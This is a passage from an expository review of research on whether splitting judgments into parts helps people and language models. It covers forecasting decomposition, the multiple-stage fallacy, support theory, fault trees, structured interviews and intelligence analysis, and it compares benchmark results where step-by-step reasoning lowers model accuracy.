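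For a more recent doctoral thesis, *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, Sroginis (2021) had people adjust a statistical sales forecast using written statements about promotions and the market, some of them overly optimistic. Those who used a system that broke this information into parts made better forecasts. They also made fewer and smaller adjustments, which may be part of the reason, since experts often adjust statistical forecasts that they should leave alone.

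Decomposition can help statistical methods too. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum split each of 12 annual series, such as car accidents and airline revenues, into parts driven by different forces. In the nine series that fully or partly met their conditions for the method, the typical forecast error fell by more than half. In the other three, splitting made little difference.

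### How many parts to use

*Judgmental forecasting*, a 2006 review by Lawrence, Goodwin and colleagues of 25 years of research, found surprisingly few experiments that compared decomposed forecasts with holistic ones. It described many proposed methods as resting on "an act of faith", or on the fact that separate parts leave a record people can inspect and defend. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a forum post that quotes the review at length, points out that splitting a sales record is also quite different from what many forecasters mean by decomposition.

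It also repeated Paul Goodwin and George Wright's warning that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are more complex or less familiar than the whole, or if making so many judgments tires people out. For example, a shop manager who has forecast Christmas sales for twenty years may be good at it but have no idea how many households are within five miles of the shop.

More parts therefore don't necessarily mean a better estimate, even without fatigue. In the worked case above, if the quantity is split into six parts, each with an independent log error of 0.6, the total has a log error of 1.47, barely better than the holistic 1.5. With seven such parts, it rises to 1.59. Splitting further helps only if the error in each part falls enough to offset the larger number of parts.

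Andradóttir and Bier (1997), in *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting*, studied decomposition into scenarios. An analyst might estimate Halden's sales next year if it refinances its loan and if it doesn't, then weight each figure by the probability of its scenario, as in the earlier bankruptcy calculation. Earlier analyses had assumed that people estimate each piece equally well however many scenarios there are, and that each set of scenarios is equally informative. Andradóttir and Bier argue that these assumptions are unreasonable, and for some of the quantities involved mathematically impossible. When they let these properties change with the number of scenarios, they found that decomposition always helps in some cases, never helps in others, and in the rest helps only near an optimal number of scenarios. Their analysis is mathematical rather than experimental,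 so it gives no single number of scenarios that suits every problem.

### Experiments since 2006

Newer experiments are more varied, and few repeat the old comparison directly. *Fermi problems as tools for understanding number generation and Benford’s law* does, using rough estimation puzzles named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for solving them by breaking them into parts. Participants answered the same questions with and without sub-questions, and the sub-questions did not make them significantly more accurate.

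The strongest recent result in favour of decomposition concerns groups. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues (2026) had 60 groups of four people discuss estimation questions in online chatrooms. They told half the groups to break each problem into smaller estimates, and the other half to share their initial guesses and combine them however they liked. In an example of the first approach, people estimate the number of steps inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk by comparing it to a 20-storey building with about 15 steps per floor. They settle on 250, but the correct answer is 206.

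The groups that decomposed the problems had lower errors, but the effect was fairly small (a standardised difference of 0.26). The study compared decomposition with pooling guesses, so it doesn't show that imposed steps work better than an open discussion in which people reason as they like. Extra effort could also explain the result. In an earlier study of 125 groups by the same team, conversations with more decomposition were longer, but length by itself did not predict accuracy.

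In a further experiment, 80 people used the method alone. Their answers also improved, but much less than those of people who used it in groups. All 80 were told to break the estimate into parts, so it is unclear how much they would have improved by simply thinking again.

*Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski, 2024) did include a control group that estimated again without being given a strategy. The study's 285 participants estimated facts about animals, such as lifespan and sleep time, and later estimated them again. Before the second estimate, one group had to think of two similar animals they knew well and estimate those, while another had to assume that their first answer was wrong and consider why. In every condition, the average of a person's two answers was more accurate than the first answer on more than half of the items.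 By that measure, the strategies did not differ significantly. Gomilsek and colleagues conclude from the size of the errors that thinking of similar animals helped more than assuming a mistake. But comparing an animal with similar ones is closer to using a base rate than to multiplying parts.

Lee and Siemsen (2017), in *Task Decomposition and Newsvendor Decision Making*, asked people how much stock to order before they knew the demand. Some chose the quantity directly, while others forecast demand, estimated its uncertainty and set a target for how often to have enough stock. Making these judgments separately could improve orders, but not reliably when demand was very uncertain or when leftover stock cost more than missed sales. In those conditions, people set the target too high or made large random errors in the separate judgments. When the software also suggested order quantities, decomposition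 worked better than direct ordering in a wider range of conditions.

The inventory result is compatible with the 1994 finding that decomposition helps most under high uncertainty. The people estimating wheat production were less uncertain about the parts than about the total, while volatile demand in the inventory task made the parts themselves hard to judge.

### Steps that people choose for themselves

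In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the steps. There is little evidence on whether people do better with supplied steps than with steps they devise themselves, which is the human counterpart of comparing a template with free reasoning. Armstrong and his co-authors tested this in 1975 with two problems and 11 students in each condition. The students who devised their own steps did worse on both problems, but the differences were not statistically significant.

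In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) trained people to build their own decompositions to check an estimate they had been given. The results suggested that people could construct complete and useful decompositions, but a false belief about a single fact could seriously bias the resulting estimate.

People without training also split questions into parts, but inconsistently. In *Deliberation in Guesstimation*, Salikutluk and Jäkel (2025) recorded ten students thinking aloud about questions such as how many people in Dhaka use a smartphone. The students gave a gut answer within 30 seconds, then had eight minutes to improve it using web search. Their second answers were significantly better, but the extra time and the search alone could explain the improvement. The students often split a question into parts, and when they couldn't answer a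 part, they replaced it with a related question that seemed easier. Of their 55 second answers, 17 were still pure guesses.

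## Do people forecast and evaluate better in parts?

When people multiply quantities, an extra part can raise or lower the result. But probabilities are never greater than 1, so each stage a forecaster adds to a chain either lowers the product or leaves it unchanged. Forecasting in stages is therefore riskier than it looks, even though the mathematics is sound.

### The chain rule and how people misuse it

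The chain rule gives the probability that several things all happen:

$$P(A_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_{n-1})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The forecaster has to estimate each stage on the assumption that every earlier stage has already happened.

In the Halden example, the chance of a failed refinancing was 30% and the chance of bankruptcy after a failed refinancing was 40%, so the chance of both is 12%. If the analyst forgot the condition and multiplied 30% by her estimate of Halden's overall chance of bankruptcy, 13.4%, she would get 4%, a third of the correct figure. The 13.4% is too low to use here because it is an average over all possible futures, and in most of them Halden gets its loan.

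Leaving out other ways the event could happen also makes the estimate too low. Halden could refinance its loan and still go bankrupt, which adds 1.4 percentage points. The error is small here but would be larger for a company with many separate ways to fail.

People also tend to avoid high probabilities. If an event has six stages, each with a true probability of 0.95, its probability is $0.95^6 = 0.74$. A cautious forecaster who says 0.85 for each stage gets $0.85^6 = 0.38$. An error of ten percentage points would hardly matter in a single forecast, but compounded over six stages it makes a likely event look unlikely. With twelve stages, the true probability is 0.54 and the cautious forecaster's is 0.14.

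### The dispute over the multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, named these errors the "multiple-stage fallacy" in a Facebook post in early 2016. His main example was an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, *Trump's Six Stages of Doom*. Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each. Since $0.5^6$ is about 1.6%, Silver put Trump's overall chance at 2%.

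By the time of the post, Trump had cleared four hurdles. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had estimated the odds for the late hurdles using his August beliefs about Trump, instead of imagining a candidate who had already been winning for months. Yudkowsky thinks even people who know the rule find this hard, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than living through it.

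To match the markets, a forecaster would have needed to give about a 90% chance of clearing one remaining hurdle and 80% for the other. Yudkowsky points out how overconfident those figures would have sounded, especially to people who have read a lot about overconfidence. But multiplying underconfident probabilities for each stage can produce an overconfident probability for the whole.

Silver later thought 2% was too low, though Trump's nomination alone doesn't prove that. In a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), he wrote that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he said the big mistake was that his early forecasts had not come from a statistical model. But if he had put each stage at 70% instead of 50%, they would have multiplied to 12%, which is within the range he later called appropriate.

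Yudkowsky was harsher about Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed what could go wrong and multiplied the chances of avoiding each problem. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his estimates were conditional, as a footnote in his original post had explained. For example, he had estimated the chance that the cryonics company would go out of business if society did not collapse. He had also considered other routes to revival and found them far less likely than the main one.

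Kaufman agreed that it is hard to imagine having seen all the earlier stages succeed, and said this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post illustrated the difficulty with Kaufman's own numbers, which implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If both did go well, one explanation might be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival. The commenter doubted that Kaufman had allowed for all such connections among the roughly 30 events on the list.

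Kaufman defended the method more generally with the example of a conversion funnel, the series of steps between visiting a website and, say, buying something. Businesses estimate the share of people who complete each step and multiply the shares, which he said works much better than guessing the overall rate. He gave no figures. A business can also measure each conditional probability directly, for example by counting how many of the people who reached the payment page went on to pay. That makes the example more favourable to his side than a presidential primary, where a forecaster has to imagine the conditional probabilities.

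Some commenters objected to the word "fallacy" because the chain rule is a theorem, so forecasting in stages can't be a mistake in itself. They also worried that the label would let critics dismiss an estimate without saying what was wrong with it. One commenter quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters forecast in stages all the time. That is weak evidence for the method, since they might have done well without it.

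Better evidence would come from people forecasting the same yes-or-no questions with and without stages, but there are few such tests. The pseudonymous blogger niplav (2024) cited little beyond the review by Lawrence and colleagues. The blogger calculated that four people spending 20 minutes on each question could make 70 forecasts in under six hours, but then ran a small test on GPT-4 instead of on people.

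### Why longer lists of possibilities get higher probabilities

Unlike the stages in a chain, which must all happen, the items in some lists are alternatives, any one of which would be enough for the event to happen. Listing alternatives tends to push estimates up.

The standard explanation is support theory, which Tversky and Koehler (1994) set out in *Support Theory*. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. In the theory, the judged probability of hypothesis $A$ rather than its alternative $B$ is

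$$P(A,B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

where $s$, the support, is how strong the evidence for a description seems to the person judging it. If $A$ is a broad category made up of $A_1$ and $A_2$, which can't both be true, then

$$s(A) \leq s(A_1 \text{ or } A_2) \leq s(A_1) + s(A_2)$$

People usually judge a category more likely when its parts are named, and more likely still when they judge each part separately and the estimates are added up. In one experiment, people put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Others, who judged the causes separately, gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

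Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same pattern among doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had the same list plus appendicitis and two more diagnoses. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

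Experienced doctors made larger errors when they considered one possibility at a time. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying later but within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years, which add up to 164% rather than 100%.

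Half of a group of medical students estimated the chance that this patient would survive his hospital stay, and the other half estimated the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, so people don't simply inflate whatever they are asked about. This total fits the formula, in which the probabilities of two opposites add up to 100%. With more than two outcomes, people compare each one with a vague "anything else", to which they give too little support.

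The wording can change decisions too. When a description of a woman with fever and a headache mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of medical students recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious diagnoses, 32% did. Both descriptions said that many diagnoses were possible.

A simple way to correct the heart attack forecasts is to divide each one by 1.64, which gives about 9%, 16%, 34% and 42%. They then add up to 100%, apart from rounding, but this method assumes that the doctors exaggerated every outcome in the same proportion.

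Hadjichristidis and colleagues reported in 1999 that naming examples of an event can lower people's estimate of its total probability, rather than raise it, if they consider those examples improbable. For instance, people could judge death from disease less likely when they see a list of obscure diseases than when they see only the word "disease".

### What people miss when a list leaves things out

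Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had already found a related problem with fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. In *Fault Trees* (1978), they used one for a car that won't start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, mischief and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches.

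Some people saw a version with three of the branches missing. Every cause that the diagram no longer showed now belonged under "all other problems", so that share should have grown to match. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) give the results in *Facts vs. Fears*:

| Participants and missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shorter tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
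| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved roughly 40% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for students with the same branches missing. That is better, but Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, and the comparison includes only 29 mechanics. In a second study, people who saw a shorter tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

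The experiment compared people's answers with each other, not with repair records, so it can't show which tree gave the more accurate estimates. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible explanations for why people neglect the missing branches: the missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or they may trust the diagram to include everything important (credibility).

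The choice of fields in a reasoning template can therefore influence the forecast before anyone considers the evidence. If the Halden template has fields for debt and sales but none for lawsuits, an analyst using it will probably give lawsuits too little weight. Judging by the fault trees, a field for "anything else" would help only a little.

Listing alternatives has the opposite effect from the multiple-stage effect. If an analyst follows a template that has her list everything that must go wrong before Halden goes bankrupt, each extra item tends to lower her estimate, whereas if she lists all the ways Halden could go bankrupt, each extra item tends to raise it. She can't count on the two effects to cancel, because their sizes depend on how many items are on each list. She could estimate the probability both ways, and a large gap between the estimates would suggest that the format was strongly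 influencing her answer.

Sometimes both effects shift an estimate in the same direction. Every step in Kaufman's cryonics estimate had to succeed, and he described the steps as ways to fail, so a longer list both lowered the product of the probabilities and made failure more prominent. He later noticed that the chance of failure for "other" reasons alone came to 75% in his first version, and he corrected this in a follow-up.

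### Structured interviews

Many judgments that people make in parts, such as whom to hire, are evaluations rather than forecasts of a single event. In hiring, the parts are usually qualities of a candidate, and employers add or average the ratings, so slightly low ratings don't compound the way slightly low probabilities do when they are multiplied together.

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions about the job, and interviewers rate the answers on a fixed scale. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the average correlation between interview results and later job performance was 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Squared, these correlations mean that structured interviews account for about 18% of the differences in performance, and unstructured ones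 for about 4%. Structured interviews had the highest average correlation of all the selection methods compared.

It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from splitting the judgment. In structured interviews, candidates also face the same questions, interviewers spend less time on small talk, and a formula often combines the ratings. Any of these could make interviews more accurate.

Kahneman's protocol grew out of an interview he designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s, which he describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Interviewers asked factual questions about six traits and scored each trait before going on to the next. The sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' later performance much better than the overall impressions they had used before. The interviewers disliked working so mechanically, so Kahneman also let them close their eyes at the end, imagine the recruit as a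 soldier, and give an overall score. That score predicted performance about as well as the sum.

The gain here seems to have come from collecting the facts and rating the traits separately, since an intuitive judgment made afterwards did as well as the formula. But this is only one case, and the new interview also changed the questions. In larger comparisons, formulas have done better against human judgment than this one did.

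### Formulas against expert judgment

Psychologists call a prediction "clinical" when a person combines the information in their head and "mechanical" when a formula or fixed rule does it. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) analysed 136 studies comparing the two, mostly in medicine and psychology. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while clinical predictions were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

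The advantage did not depend on how experienced the judges were or what kind of data they had, though clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview, perhaps because a vivid conversation is hard to weigh against a test score.

These studies are better evidence about the combining rule than the research on interviews is, because they compare ways of using information already collected about a case. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) found the same advantage in hiring, where formulas predicted job performance more than 50% better than holistic judgments did, even when the judges were experts who knew the jobs.

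One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so it adds none of the noise that Kahneman and his co-authors found in professional judgments.

Many of the formulas in this research had weights fitted to past outcomes, which someone writing a template for a rare event usually doesn't have. The lack of data may matter less than it seems. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes reported that formulas that gave every factor equal weight also tended to predict better than experts. People still had to choose the factors and decide whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. So human judgment may be more useful for choosing the factors than for combining them.

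The Halden template could use this approach to compare companies. An analyst could rate each company's debt, sales and cash, then rank the companies by their totals. To turn the totals into probabilities of bankruptcy, she would still need data on how often companies with similar totals had failed.

### A template for intelligence analysts

The closest human equivalent of a reasoning template may be the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed it to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favourite explanation. The analyst lists all reasonable hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then takes each item of evidence in turn and marks whether it is consistent with each hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis doesn't help to choose between them. The analyst favours the hypothesis with the least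 evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not on a task for which the correct probabilities could be calculated. The analysts trained in ACH didn't follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

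In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami also compared analysts who used ACH with analysts who used no particular method. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the other group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. The two papers share two authors, so their agreement adds less evidence than a test by an independent team would.

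Better judgment of the parts therefore didn't lead to a better answer. One possible reason is how ACH combines the evidence. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether Halden paid a supplier late because it was short of cash or because of a software fault. Two pieces of evidence are each twice as likely if there was a fault as if the company was short of cash. A third is twenty times as likely if it was short of cash. If the analyst counts the evidence against each explanation, there are two pieces against the cash shortage and one against the fault, so the fault looks like the better explanation. But if the three pieces are independent, together they favour the cash shortage by $20 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 5$ to 1. The table also leaves out how common each cause was to begin with.

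Heuer warned analysts not to base their conclusion on the table alone, so ACH splits up the evidence but leaves the final step to judgment. In the 2018 study, both groups gave higher probabilities to possibilities that the researchers had described in more detail, as support theory predicts. Accuracy did improve when the researchers took the analysts' finished answers, adjusted each person's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaged them across people. This reduced the average error by 61%.

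## On which tasks does reasoning in words make people and models worse?

In the research described so far, splitting up a judgment made it worse when people estimated or combined the parts badly. Psychologists have also found tasks on which people do worse just because they put their thoughts into words. If language models do worse on the same tasks, a template could make an answer worse even when every field in it is sensible.

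The tasks on which reasoning in words makes people and models worse are exceptions. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) note in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* that people who think for longer are more likely to avoid a tempting wrong answer. The paper reviews the human research and then tests models on six of the exceptions.

### Hidden rules and rules with exceptions

Artificial grammar experiments test whether people can learn rules they can't state. Participants study strings of letters from a hidden system that works like a map. Each arrow carries a letter, and any route from the start to the exit spells a valid string. On a small map, an arrow marked T might lead from the start to a point with two arrows, one marked P that loops back to the same point and one marked S that leads to the exit. TS, TPS and TPPS would be valid, but TPXS would not.

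After seeing enough examples, people can usually tell new valid strings from invalid ones, but they can't explain how. According to Liu and colleagues, telling people to look for the rules made them worse at this in some experiments but not in others. Marte Fallshore and Jonathan Schooler found in 1993 that people also classified strings less accurately when they had to put their thinking into words.

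Explaining can also impair learning. Joseph Williams, Tania Lombrozo and colleagues found that asking people to explain their observations helps them discover broad, simple patterns. But when the pattern had exceptions, people who explained learned more slowly and made more errors. They tended to look for a general rule when memorising individual cases would have worked better.

### Describing a face

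The best-known finding comes from a 1990 paper by Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler. They showed people a video of a bank robbery, then asked some to describe the robber in writing and the others to do an unrelated writing task. Those who described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up of eight photographs. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called this effect verbal overshadowing. It did not occur with material that is easy to put into words, such as a spoken statement.

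The results of later studies varied a lot, and a 2001 meta-analysis estimated the average effect on line-ups at about 12 points. That estimate may have been too high, because the studies were small and reported more significant results than studies of that size should produce. This suggests that some failures went unpublished.

*Registered Replication Report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014) presents a much larger test, in which 31 laboratories repeated the experiment with the original video and a plan fixed in advance. They found that describing the robber lowered correct identifications by only 4 points. But the plan mistakenly had participants write their descriptions straight after the video and then do a crossword for 20 minutes, when the crossword should have come first. Twenty-two of the laboratories then ran the intended order and found a drop of 16 points, with all 22 results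 in the same direction.

So the effect is real, but it depends heavily on timing, and it may reflect greater caution rather than worse memory. Among participants who failed to pick the robber, those who had described him were more likely to say he wasn't in the line-up and less likely to pick the wrong man. The robber was in every line-up, so greater caution alone would have led to fewer correct identifications. Alogna and colleagues point out that line-ups without the robber would help to separate the two explanations.

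### Giving reasons for a preference

In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had students rate five strawberry jams that expert tasters had already ranked. Among students who only tasted the jams, ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking. Among students who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them, the average correlation was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler think people give the reasons that are easiest to put into words and then change their preferences to fit.

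Expert opinion is a debatable standard here, since a student who likes a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. The effect also depends on the task. John McMackin and Paul Slovic reported in 2000 that giving reasons made people worse at judging advertisements but better at estimating facts.

### Three tasks on which models did worse

Liu and colleagues tested whether findings like these predict where free reasoning harms models. They adapted one experiment for each of six kinds of task and compared step-by-step reasoning prompts with direct-answer prompts.

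The grammar task used 100 randomly generated grammars. In each problem, the model was given 15 valid strings from one grammar and had to classify a new string as valid or invalid. Each grammar had 44 new strings, for a total of 4,400 problems. Half of the new strings were valid, and the rest were made by changing one letter in a valid string, so guessing would get 50%.

In each of the face task's 500 problems, the model saw a computer-generated face and had to find the same person among five candidates. All five candidates shared seven features, including age group, eye colour and hair length, so an ordinary description could not identify the right person. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

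In the third task, the model had to learn to sort ten vehicles into two classes. One feature predicted the class for eight of the ten, three features were irrelevant, and the licence plate was unique to each vehicle. The model was shown the right answer after each guess, and it went through the list until it got all ten right in one pass or had made 15 passes. The models reasoned before each guess, whereas the people in the original experiment explained each answer after hearing whether they were right.

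Each cell in the table gives the result for direct answers, then for free reasoning:

| Model | Grammar, % correct | Faces, % correct | Vehicles, average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 → 64.4 | 64.0 → 51.2 | 2.9 → 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 → 62.7 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 → 67.7 | 97.8 → 94.8 | 2.3 → 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 → 62.0 | 66.0 → 54.6 | not tested |

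Four Llama models also scored 2 to 9 points lower on the grammar task with free reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that didn't get worse, and its small gain was not statistically significant. On a sample of 440 problems, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 57.7%, while GPT-4o answering directly got 94.0%. That is the largest gap on the grammar task, but it compares two different models, because the researchers could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning.

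In the vehicle task, GPT-4o's errors look much like the human ones. Although the correct answers were in its prompt throughout, with free reasoning it still averaged only eight correct vehicles out of ten after 15 passes, the same number that the general rule covers.

The models' face results are less like the human ones, because people have to remember the robber, whereas the models could look at all the pictures while they answered. Fading memory therefore can't explain why the models did worse.

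### Three tasks without consistent harm

The other three tasks gave mixed results. In the first, which tested whether models notice contradictions, people become worse at noticing that two statements are inconsistent when asked to explain how both could be true. But when the models reasoned first, GPT-4o improved from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of such pairs, and Llama 3.1 70B improved from 55.6% to 81.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which did better than GPT-4o and Llama without reasoning, lost between 4 and 8 points on the two larger sets.

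In the second task, one of two cups of different sizes is partly full, and the goal is to work out how much water the other needs for both to spill when tilted to the same angle. People do better if they imagine tilting the cups than if they reason in words. The models got between 35% and 42% right when they answered directly and between 31% and 40% when they reasoned freely. None of the differences was statistically significant.

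In the third task, models had to choose the best of four apartments from a long list of features. Reasoning usually helped. On the easiest choices, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 81% to 95%. Llama 3.1 70B got much worse, but mainly because it often reasoned without giving an answer.

Liu and colleagues explain these results by differences between people and models. Models are trained on a great deal of formal logic, which the people in the contradiction experiment had not studied. Models also have no experience of tilting a cup, so they lack the physical intuition that reasoning in words can disrupt in people. And models have every feature of an apartment available in the prompt, while people have to remember them. These explanations are plausible, but Liu and colleagues didn't test them, and they acknowledge that their changes to the tasks could also be responsible.

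The human effect in the apartment task may not be real. The task comes from a 2004 paper by Ap Dijksterhuis, who found that people chose better after a distracting task than after deliberating. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with 399 people in *On Making the Right Choice* (2015) and found no such advantage. In their meta-analysis, the advantage appeared only in small studies.

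### How common the harm is

Sprague, Yin and colleagues reviewed a wider range of tasks, although the models they covered date from 2024 or earlier. In the papers they analysed, chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14 points on symbolic tasks, 12 on maths and 7 on logic. On other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

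To check whether they had chosen tasks where reasoning was unusually harmful, Liu and colleagues randomly drew 50 comparisons, the number in their own study, from 378 in the same review. They repeated this 100,000 times, and no draw had an average loss as large as theirs. So the human research was a good guide to where reasoning might fail, even though only half of the tasks showed consistent harm.

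Models trained to reason gain much more from reasoning on hard problems than on simple ones. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that turning on Claude Sonnet 4's thinking mode raised its accuracy from 32.1% to 58.3% on hard puzzles and competition maths, but only from 97.4% to 99.3% on simple questions. Their choice of questions exaggerates this contrast. They kept hard tasks only if a small model that reasoned had clearly beaten a large one that didn't, and most of the simple questions were ones that another model had answered correctly eight times out of eight.

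Everyday trick questions fall somewhere in between. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) asked models questions such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an office across the street. Extended thinking raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 77.3% to 80.3% and GPT-5.4's from 70.7% to 74.0%. Scores fell on some types of question, but each type had only five questions.

### Images and strings in newer models

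Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the grammar, face or vehicle tests on current models. The closest recent work, Chenhao Zhang's *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026), tested eight open models on 2,850 questions about where things are in a picture, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. Short step-by-step reasoning made six models significantly worse, by 1 to 9 points, and improved one. Only three did worse when the results left out one set of pictures, in which the front shape was always drawn larger.

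Meaningless text of the same length made little difference, so the harm came from what the models wrote. To find out how, Zhang mirrored photographs, which swaps left and right and so reverses the correct answer. When seven models answered directly, mirroring shifted their answers by an average of 70 percentage points. Zhang then gave each model the mirrored photograph together with the reasoning it had written about the original, minus the conclusion. Mirroring now shifted the answers by only 3 points, so the models hardly used the picture once they had written, for example, that a cup was left of a plate.

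This could also explain the earlier face results, since a model that relies on its own description can't choose between people who all match it. But the strongest models no longer seem to have this problem. On a harder set of overlapping shapes, reasoning changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon by less than two points. When the picture contradicted what they had written, they followed the picture. Claude and GPT did more hidden reasoning when they gave the final answer, which may be how they caught the contradiction.

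Thinking can still make some smaller models worse at judging strings of letters. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise palindromes, which are strings that read the same in both directions. Thinking raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt had no worked examples, but lowered it from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt had four. The drop was almost entirely due to the model failing to recognise real palindromes. Gemma4-31B, another open model, did about equally well with and without thinking on the easier tasks.

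The palindrome result is similar to the grammar result, but the same explanation can't account for both, because the rule for palindromes is easy to put into words. A model that checked the letters one by one should get every answer right.

### Social judgment

Results are mixed on whether verbal reasoning hurts performance on social tasks. It might, because people often read others' intentions and feelings without being able to say how.

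*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on three tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. Reasoning models did better in every pairing on ToMBench, which covers a wide range of mental states, and worse in every pairing on ToMATO, which uses conversations. Results were mixed on HiToM, which asks about nested beliefs such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Ordinary models improved on HiToM when prompted to reason step by step. DeepSeek-V3, for example, went from 66.5% to 72.3%.

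On HiToM, longer reasoning went with more errors, but a limit on output length may partly explain this. Gong and colleagues capped outputs at 2,048 tokens where they could, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. Errors by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, peaked at that length, so some of them may be answers that the limit cut off.

For a test of persuasion, Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026), in *PERSO*, used 200 threads from a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. A model had to predict what the original poster would believe, feel and intend after reading a comment, and to pick which of two comments had changed the poster's mind. These are the results for the largest Qwen3.5 model:

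| Task | Thinking off, % correct | Thinking on, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 41.0 | 48.75 |
| Belief | 80.5 | 79.0 |
| Intent | 75.0 | 74.5 |
| More persuasive comment | 76.0 | 73.0 |

The gain on emotion is 31 questions out of 400. The losses on belief and on persuasive comments are six questions each and could easily be chance. It would be surprising for emotion to show the largest gain if reasoning in words interfered with intuition. A middle-sized model from the same family also improved on emotion but lost 7 points on intent.

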